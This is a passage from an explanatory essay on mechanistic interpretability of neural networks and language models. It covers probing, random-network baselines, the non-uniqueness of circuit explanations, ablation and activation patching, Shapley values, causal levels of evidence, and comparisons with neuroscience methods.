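That is a good answer about randomness and complexity, but it doesn't fully answer the point about software. Every game on a general-purpose processor uses the same circuits for addition, so a search for parts specific to one game was likely to mislead. A brain region can be more specialised than that. The three games also differ in many ways, whereas Kanwisher's comparison of faces with objects tried to isolate one process. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have searched for adders if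 they had known that processors have them. Their experiment is therefore a strong argument against collecting data without a theory, but a weaker one against forward inference, which starts from rival theories.

### Reading a property from a network

Engineers choose how a neural network learns, and training sets its weights, but nobody writes down the steps that the trained network uses. **Mechanistic interpretability** is the attempt to work out those steps afterwards, though Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that people also use the term for any study of a model's internals, or for the work of one community.

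One of the older methods is **probing**, which means training a simple classifier to read a property from a network's internal activity. Suppose a language model reads several hundred film reviews, and a researcher records one layer's activity for each as a list of numbers, h. The probe learns a weight for each number and then estimates

P(positive review) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h is the weighted sum and b is a constant. If the probe correctly sorts reviews that it wasn't trained on, the layer contains decodable information about sentiment.

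*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, producing a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. Doubts soon followed. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations of words than from trained ones.

Even a well-designed probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activity. In 2021 Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. This isn't surprising, because a network that only has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical may still pass along enough about the sentence's words to reveal its sentiment. The same year, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on a property.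 Their alternative, amnesic probing, removes information about the property from the activity and checks whether the behaviour changes.

Hu and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises with brains. In a 2018 study they cite, researchers could decode a picture's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the picture.

### A dead salmon and a random network

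In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They ran a standard analysis, deliberately without correcting for the number of tests, and found voxels that seemed to respond. When thousands of voxels are tested, some will pass a threshold by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar demonstration using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activity correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe also performed better than guessing.

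Correcting for the number of tests removes chance correlations, but some misleading results remain because a random network can contain real information. Such a network gives each word its own arbitrary pattern of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "dreadful" usually comes from a negative review. The probe can then predict sentiment even though the network has learned nothing about it.

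The remedy is to repeat the analysis on randomised copies of the network. If training made no difference, a trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of scoring higher than all of 20 such copies. Brain researchers have no equivalent, since they can't build a brain with normal anatomy and random connection strengths.

More elaborate methods need this check too. A **sparse autoencoder** represents a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than single units, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders also produced apparently interpretable features from random networks.

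### Over 45,000 explanations of one small network

Randomised copies help to show whether a finding depends on training, but not whether it is the only explanation of what the trained network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and had learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

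At least two methods give the right output. One checks that at least one of A and B is on, and that they are not both on. The other checks whether A is on without B, or B without A.

| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns differ, so someone who can look inside the network should be able to tell which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues tried the two main ways of doing this.

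One way to interpret a neural network is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after the researcher deletes everything else, and then interpret each unit in it as a logical operation. One network studied this way contained 85 such circuits. Together they had 45,543 interpretations that were consistent with their activity, an average of about 536 per circuit.

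The other way starts with a method and looks for units whose activity matches its intermediate steps. To check a match, the researcher copies those units' activity from one run into another and sees whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that method. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate methods and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Deleting the rest of the network can show that a circuit does the job by itself, but not that the intact network relies on it. The 85 circuits are therefore sufficient theories, and there was no reason to expect this test to leave only one. The 159 matches are more troubling because that test intervenes on the intact network and still doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

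The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units each to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Large language models may differ from these toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that somebody would have to show why.

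Moore's theorem concerned a machine whose inner workings couldn't be inspected. In this experiment, the researchers knew every weight and could calculate the network's output for any input, but they still couldn't determine which simpler method correctly described how the network produced those outputs.

### Switching parts off and swapping activity

Researchers usually intervene on networks in one of two ways. In **ablation**, they replace a component's activity with zero or an average value and run the network again. In **activation patching**, they copy a component's activity from one run into another.

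Suppose a model gives "The film was wonderful" a 90% chance of being a positive review and "The film was dreadful" a 10% chance. A researcher saves one component's activity from the first run and inserts it while the model reads the second sentence. If the model now gives "dreadful" a 70% chance of being positive, the patch has recovered

(70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 75%

of the difference. Patching in the other direction, from "dreadful" into "wonderful", tests whether the model can still reach the positive verdict without that component's usual activity.

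Removing one part at a time can be misleading even in a tiny network. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing neuron 0 hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Removing the neuron also removes that connection, so the neuron presumably harmed the network's play when only the connection was cut.

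Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend removing parts in many combinations. They then calculate each part's **Shapley value**, a measure from game theory that averages the difference the part makes when added to different groups of the others. Suppose a network scores 100 if it has part A, part B or both, and 0 if it has neither. Removing either part alone changes nothing, so both look useless. But whichever part is added first raises the score by 100, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each part has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important unit in their network.

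Twenty parts have about a million combinations, so researchers have to sample them. In a large language model, even a big sample covers a negligible fraction of the combinations. Averaging over the sampled combinations also leaves out what each part does.

Large networks can compensate for damage too. In a language model, attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, who found that when they ablated heads, later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. If a head normally adds 4 points to the evidence for "positive", and later components add 3 extra points when it is missing, ablating the head lowers the total by only 1 point and so understates its contribution.

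The zebra finches took days to recover their song, but a language model compensates within a single run, without changing its weights. Researchers can therefore hold the later components at their original values and measure all 4 points that the head adds directly. If they let those components compensate, they measure what the whole network loses without the head, so neither number is the head's true importance.

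### What a patching result supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's three levels to sort out claims like these. For sentiment, the levels look like this:

| Level | Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | This layer's activity indicates whether a review is positive | A probe |
| Intervention | Changing the activity changes the model's verdicts, on average | Ablation or patching on many reviews |
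| Counterfactual | The model would have judged this review differently if the activity had been different | A comparison for the same review, with a clear statement of what stays fixed |

Joshi and colleagues argue that when patching a component changes a model's sentiment classification, this shows only that changing the component is sufficient to shift the classification in the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the component is the only mechanism for sentiment, as people often conclude, because changing another component might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the component is necessary, because the model might produce its usual classification without it.

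Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim and think such claims are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest case, a single input to a network. A network with fixed weights and no randomness can process the same input twice, once intact and once with a component ablated, which allows an exact comparison that brain stimulation can't provide because the same trial can't be repeated in the same brain. The result still depends on whether ablation sets the component's activity to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and it may not hold for other inputs.

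Exact interventions also can't separate properties that always occur together. Suppose every positive review in the data is of a comedy and every negative one is of a horror film. A component that seems to represent sentiment might represent genre instead, and patching between these reviews would give the same result either way. To tell these apart, the researcher needs reviews that praise horror films and criticise comedies. Joshi and colleagues discuss a kind of autoencoder that is mathematically guaranteed to recover separate concepts, but the guarantee fails for sentiment and topic if the two always change together in the data.

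Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. The wording of about half could suggest a stronger claim than the method supported. They judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the survey is better evidence of unclear writing than of false results.

### From a component to a mechanism

Patching may find a component that affects a model's verdicts on sentiment. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, warn that many studies stop there, as many brain studies do. In their example, finding the layers that carry a fact doesn't guarantee that changing those layers is a good way to edit the fact, perhaps because researchers have misunderstood what the layers do.

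Hu and colleagues set out five questions that lead from a finding to a mechanism. Applied to sentiment, they are roughly:

1. **What is the right thing to study?** It might be a single unit, a pattern across many units or a circuit.
2. **Does the model use the information?** A probe can't answer this, but removing the information can.
3. **What does the component do?** It might detect emotional words, reverse their meaning after "not", or pass on a result from elsewhere.
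4. **How do the components depend on one another?** The one that handles "not" might need the output of the one that detects "bad".
5. **What stays the same in other conditions?** A researcher could train the network again from a different random start, or use a larger one.

The third question needs a more specific experiment than ablation. If a component reverses meanings, disabling it should change the network's classification of "not bad" but not of "bad". Disabling a component that detects emotional words should change both.

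Hu and colleagues add that every answer depends on how researchers measure. Patching results, for example, can change with the choice of the second sentence and of the score. Hu and colleagues also expect researchers to return to earlier questions as they learn more, and studies they cite suggest why the fifth question can lead back to the first. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders, individual features often differ between them, but the broader space that the features cover is more stable. In some language models, a circuit's method stays fairly consistent across training and model size, even as the components that carry it out change. In such cases, a theory about particular units would fail, but a theory about the method might still hold.

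### Does a language model have a workspace?

Some comparisons between networks and brains involve a whole theory of the mind. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported structure in language models that resembles the workspace in global neuronal workspace theory, according to which the brain broadcasts some information widely.

If probes can read the same information in many parts of a model, the information is widely available, but the model may not use it. A better test would change the information in the supposed workspace and check whether many different abilities change to match. For example, if a researcher replaced "Paris" with "Rome" there, the model's answers about the country, the language and the currency before the euro should change to Italy, Italian and the lira.

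Part of the resemblance also follows from the transformer's design. Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, so even a transformer with random weights makes information widely available. The theory also requires selection, meaning that only some information gets into the workspace. A convincing study would have to find that selection and show that it doesn't appear in copies of the model with randomised weights.

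Even after a successful test, one remaining step is to establish whether the result applies to people. Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism in a model is a source of hypotheses about the world outside it, and that testing those hypotheses takes independent evidence. Finding a workspace in a language model therefore wouldn't show that people have one, and it wouldn't change the fact that the workspace theory's prediction about a picture disappearing failed.

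The other step is to infer consciousness from a workspace. Someone who believes that the right kind of workspace is enough for consciousness in any system would have a reason to take seriously the possibility that the model is conscious, but someone who accepts workspace theory only as an account of human brains would not. Supporters of integrated information theory would want to examine the computer's physical circuits, because on their theory consciousness depends on those circuits and not on the program they run. The comparison can therefore support a claim about how a model organises information without supporting the claim that it has experiences.

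### What complete access changes

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that researchers can study artificial networks rigorously, unlike the human brain, because they can intervene on them. Researchers also intervene on brains by stimulating them, but they have far more access to artificial networks. With a full copy of a network, they can record every unit, change any number exactly, repeat a run as often as they like, and train new networks from scratch.

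| Problem in brain research | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| A voxel pools thousands of neurons | Solved: every unit has its own record |
| An unmeasured region may drive two others | Mostly solved: the network has no hidden parts, though the inputs can still mix properties together |
| Damage and stimulation affect neighbouring tissue | Solved for the change itself, but its effects still spread |
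| The same trial can't happen twice | Solved if the run has no randomness |
| Decodable information may go unused | Remains until someone intervenes |
| Several parts can do the same job | Remains, though researchers can test more combinations |
| Several explanations fit the data | Reduced, but often remains |
| Psychological terms are vague | Remains |

Perfect access to a network removes one of Uttal's five grounds, lost information, and much of another, unreliability. Words such as "honesty" or "attention" are no clearer when researchers apply them to a network. A resemblance between a unit's activity and a mental process is also no better as an explanation, though it is much easier to test. Underdetermination remains in the weaker form that Méloux and colleagues found, in which the usual tests do not distinguish between competing explanations.

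*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls one source of this problem **overdetermination**, which occurs when several mechanisms in the same network are each sufficient for a behaviour, similar to degeneracy within one brain. If a network contains two working routes to the same answer, the correct theory includes both. So a failure to find a unique explanation can be a finding about the network rather than a fault in the method.

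### Is useful prediction enough?

Some researchers think the search for a unique explanation is a mistake. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose test tasks that matter for a practical goal and judge their methods by the results. On this view, if a probe reliably picks out negative reviews, or changing a model's activity reliably makes it more polite, it doesn't matter whether another explanation fits equally well.

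*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares much of this outlook. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network, and measures its error as

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's answer, explanation's answer)

where e is the explanation and D is the size of the mismatch between the two answers. No single explanation is correct for every purpose, because people choose the questions. Once they have chosen, though, which explanation has the smallest error is a matter of fact. Two or more can tie, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' network. If several explanations tie with no error at all, dropping questions can never break the tie, but adding questions can.

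The practical view is right about many everyday uses, just as the harbour master's formula is enough to print a tide table. But Joshi and colleagues object that success on test tasks isn't guaranteed to carry over to new conditions. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question. In the comedy and horror example, a probe for sentiment and a probe for the type of film would get identical scores on the original reviews, but they would give different results on a positive review of a horror film.

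Useful results also need the same checks as other results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if a practical test has no random baseline, a method that has found nothing can still pass it. The further claim that a network uses a particular algorithm requires evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from other candidates.
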